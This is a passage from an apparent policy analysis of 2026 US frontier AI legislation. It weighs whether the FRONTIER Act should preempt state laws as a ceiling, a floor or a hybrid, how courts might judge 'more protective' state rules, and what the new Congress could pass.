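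Supporters of a deal can reply that safety groups should not delay a national frontier law over disputes about chatbots or hiring software. Knapp, who comes closest to this position, argues that without a federal framework, developers lack clear legal obligations, federal agencies lack formal direction, and the public cannot easily tell who is responsible for overseeing the most advanced systems. If a catastrophe is possible within a few years, delaying those rules out of loyalty to allies who want to protect an unrelated state law could do serious harm.

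The coalition's history supports this reply. In May 2025, when Demand Progress (2025) organised a letter against the moratorium, the signatories wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. They promised only to oppose the moratorium together, not to oppose every later bill that preempted any state law. The groups behind the People-First Chatbot Act were also seeking their own law without waiting for a frontier law.

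But this reply works only when the disputes are separate. GAAIA linked them, because it would have preempted California's training-data law and the Texas ban in exchange for the frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act keeps them separate except in its incident clause.

There is little public evidence of a split. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the June letter with the unions and praised the FRONTIER Act in July. ARI and Encode did not sign that letter, but both had backed the May petition, which Public Citizen also supported, and ARI published the state lawmakers' letter two days before the unions' letter. The AFL-CIO and ARI both signed a statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that federal AI legislation "should be a floor, not a ceiling".

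The most bitter public arguments of 2026 were between ARI and Trahan, and between Anthropic and safety advocates who thought its draft bill too weak. But nobody has yet had to vote on the FRONTIER Act, and an organisation risks very little by praising a bill that has not moved. The alliance would be under much more strain if House leaders scheduled a vote on a frontier-only ceiling and the unions asked safety groups to help defeat it.

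## Would a federal floor end the disagreement?

House leaders may never hold a vote on a frontier-only ceiling. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws more protective than the bill and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under that version, safety advocates could have federal audits and emergency orders while states stayed free to demand more. That would settle most of their argument about preemption, but it would remove most of what companies hoped for from the bill.

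According to Lau and colleagues, Politico also reported that the new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build its own successors largely without people. The July bill relied mainly on safety plans and regular risk summaries to address models used inside a company.

Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The floor is therefore still one sponsor's proposal, and its effect will depend on its unpublished wording.

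### What can the new Congress pass?

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The table uses Lau and colleagues' seat counts and assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| | Democratic seats from January | Votes needed to pass a bill | Republicans needed to pass it | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | At least 259 of 435 | 218 | None | Up to 31 |
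| Senate | 56 of 100 | 60 to end a filibuster, then a majority | 4 | 11 |

House Democrats can pass a federal floor by themselves, but 41 senators can block almost any bill. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). From January, Republicans will have enough seats to do the same. Budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, but Senate rules keep out provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, such as a duty to publish safety plans.

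President Trump could also veto the bill. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and has fought state AI laws, so a law that added federal duties and left California free to go further would give him little of what he wants.

Republicans control the House until the current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Trahan will then need Obernolte less in the House, but his support could help her find four Republican senators. The July bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but they had backed a bill with a ceiling.

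Restoring the ceiling to win Republicans would lose Democratic votes. Ted Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a floor. Other Democrats want far more than Trahan's rewrite offers. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place, whereas Trahan would have developers disclose the practice and submit to audits.

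### What would companies still be paying for?

In June, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that GAAIA "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal floor would address that objection, because states could pass stricter rules after a disaster, or in 2028 if AI advanced faster than Congress expected. Bullock objected to GAAIA because of its preemption, so on his reasoning the same duties with a floor would be worth having. ARI would still object that developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, but it could take that complaint to a state legislature.

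Companies would lose protection from future state laws, the most valuable part of the trade for them. In the earlier bargaining example, which used invented numbers, companies would accept up to $60 million in federal duties in return for a ceiling, because it would spare them $40 million in existing state costs and a 50% chance of another $40 million from a fourth state's testing law.

Suppose instead that Congress enacted a floor strict enough to displace all the existing state laws, but the fourth state could still pass its testing law. Companies would still expect to pay $20 million for that law, so they would accept at most $40 million in federal duties. They would oppose the $50 million federal bill that they would have accepted with a ceiling. Advocates would keep their chance of getting the testing law, so they would need only $30 million from the federal bill and would gladly accept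 $50 million. Congress would have to pass the $50 million floor over the companies' objections, as with ordinary regulation.

The elections probably widened this gap. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. If new state laws are more likely as a result, a federal floor is worth less to companies.

The chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue as companies and consumers adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in a dispute over safety plans, audits and incident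 reports from a handful of developers.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at the December 1 panel that Keith covered. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. A floor would not resolve such a conflict if each state could claim that its own rule was more protective. The three state frontier laws contain no such contradiction, but a floor would still let each state add requirements, so it would not guarantee the uniformity Schruers wants.

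Companies might still benefit from a federal floor. It would remove weaker state rules that duplicate the federal ones, and state legislators satisfied with the federal law might not write their own. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the panel that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard in this way.

Butler's proposal, to match the strongest state rules and rely on ordinary conflict preemption, is close to a floor but would protect states less securely. A company could argue, as in *Geier*, that a stricter state rule obstructs a federal scheme. An express clause saving more protective state laws would make that argument much harder. EPIC should therefore prefer such a clause to its own suggestion, if the clause has a good test for "more protective". EPIC has reason to care about the details because it complained that Colorado's weaker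 replacement law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Who decides what is "more protective"?

If Congress enacted a floor with the July bill's duties, federal law would require audits and give developers 72 hours to report most incidents. Suppose Doug Fiefia then brought back his Utah bill with its safety plans and whistleblowers' right to sue, but with a 24-hour deadline for reporting every safety incident and no audit requirement. If it passed, Utah's law would be stronger than federal law on reporting speed but weaker on audits.

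A court could compare the laws provision by provision. Utah's 24-hour deadline would then survive because it is shorter than the federal one. Utah's lack of an audit requirement would not matter, because the federal requirement would apply there anyway. A large developer would report to Utah within 24 hours and to the Commerce Department within 72, and hire an auditor every year.

Or the court could judge each law **as a whole**. It would have to decide whether two days' earlier warning and a right to sue were worth more than a yearly audit, with no common unit for comparing them. The results could be odd in either direction:

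| Part of the Utah law | Provision by provision | Whole law found less protective | Whole law found more protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour incident reports | Survive | Displaced, though no federal rule is as fast | Survive |
| Safety plans with no minimum standards | Displaced where stricter federal plans apply | Displaced | Survive, duplicating the federal plans |
| No audit requirement | Irrelevant | Counts against the law | Outweighed by its other parts |

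Judging a state law as a whole makes sense when it would replace the federal one. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state run its own workplace safety programme in place of the federal one if it is at least as effective, so officials need to compare the two. Utah's frontier law would add to the federal duties without replacing them, so a court would do better to ask whether each state duty requires something useful that the federal law does not. Federal health-privacy rules already work roughly like this, preserving individual provisions of state law that are "more stringent".

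Comparing single provisions still takes judgement. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. If Utah required reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been injured, its rule would be faster but narrower than the federal one. A court could keep the faster deadline for injuries and apply the federal rule to everything else.

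A stricter rule can also make people less safe. Suppose a state required developers to publish the full details of a security flaw within a day, before anyone could fix it. That would be more stringent than a federal rule allowing redactions, but it might help attackers. Trahan's summary refers to "more protective" laws, while Lau and colleagues say Politico reported that only "less stringent" state laws would be preempted. The statute's wording could therefore decide which state laws survive.

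The test could also displace much of the three existing state frontier laws. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, and the ordinary deadlines in New York and Illinois are also 72 hours. If a state rule has to exceed the federal one to survive, all three deadlines would be displaced. Advocates would lose little if the federal duties worked, but if officials later stopped enforcing them, states might have no law to fall back on until they passed stronger ones.

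Whether SB 53's safety plan requirement is more protective than the federal standards could depend on the company. Some established developers would need a plan under SB 53 but spend too little on AI to need one under the July bill. SB 53's requirement is more protective in their case, but probably not in the case of a developer that also has to meet the federal standards.

Timing is another problem, because the July bill would give large developers a year to write their safety plans. A court that compared SB 53 with the federal duty as written might find California's requirement displaced on the day the president signed the bill. If the court compared only the rules in force, SB 53 would stand until the federal plans were due. Even with a floor, Congress would therefore need to delay preemption or tell courts to compare only duties in force.

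Congress also has to choose who decides whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 financial privacy law, lets states give consumers stronger protection and assigned that decision to a federal agency, originally the Federal Trade Commission. An agency can decide faster than a court and apply one approach across the country. But the Commerce Department would be an unwise choice for a frontier law, since Trump's 2025 order told it to identify "onerous" state AI laws.

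Courts are slower, and a state might suspend its law while it waits, as Colorado did. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping a state law in force until a court issues a final judgment that it is weaker than the federal law. Anthropic's June framework would also have courts resolve ambiguity in the states' favour. That default suits a floor because wrongly keeping a weak rule, which gives companies some extra work, does less harm than wrongly striking down a strong rule that protects the public.

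### Could Congress combine a floor and a ceiling?

Congress could set a floor for audits and a ceiling for reporting forms. States could require tougher audits, but a developer would report each incident once, on one federal form, and the federal government would send copies to the states. The July bill already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports, and California may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own.

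With the invented numbers, this arrangement would also remove the duplicate filing that the fourth state's law would have caused. Companies would accept up to $45 million in federal duties, compared with $40 million under a plain floor, but would still reject the $50 million bill. Advocates would still need only $30 million. The two sides would have as much to gain from a deal as they did with a full ceiling, because both designs eliminate all the wasted paperwork.

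It is difficult to separate the reporting form from the duty to report. A rule about which boxes to fill in plainly concerns only the form, but the list of incidents to report is part of the duty. So is the deadline, because officials can do more with an early warning. If the federal ceiling covered all "reporting", Utah would lose its 24-hour rule and California could not add incidents that occur during training. Congress could require states to use the common form while letting them add incidents and set shorter deadlines.

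Federal and state audits could share work in a similar way. Schruers wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before requiring one, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. With a common standard, a state could add questions to the federal audit, and the developer would not need a second auditor to examine the same records.

**A ban on state law that lapses if the agency misses its deadlines** would offer companies more. The July bill gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan: minimum requirements for safety plans, licensing rules for independent verification organizations, and criteria for when a changed model or plan counts as modified. If a set was late, Congress could suspend the ban on state law covering the same subject. For example, if the licensing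 rules were not out by day 181, states could license verification organizations themselves until the federal rules were issued.

This differs from delayed preemption because states would lose their powers at the start and regain them only if the agency failed. They would be unable to enforce the affected laws for the first 180 days even if officials did nothing. The agency could also keep the ceiling in place by publishing minimal rules on time. If the ceiling did lapse, a state without a suitable law might have to wait for its next legislative session to pass one. Congress could let states pass laws in advance that took effect when the ceiling lapsed, but the July bill bars states from adopting such laws as well as enforcing them.

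Bullock might accept a lapsing ceiling, since he was willing to trade state rules for robust federal ones on the same subjects. ARI has also left room for narrow preemption under strict conditions. Lieu's position would rule out a lapsing ceiling, and Democrats have little need to offer one in the House, where they hold at least 259 seats. They would have more reason to offer one in the Senate if a ceiling that the agency could lose won the support of the four Republicans they need.
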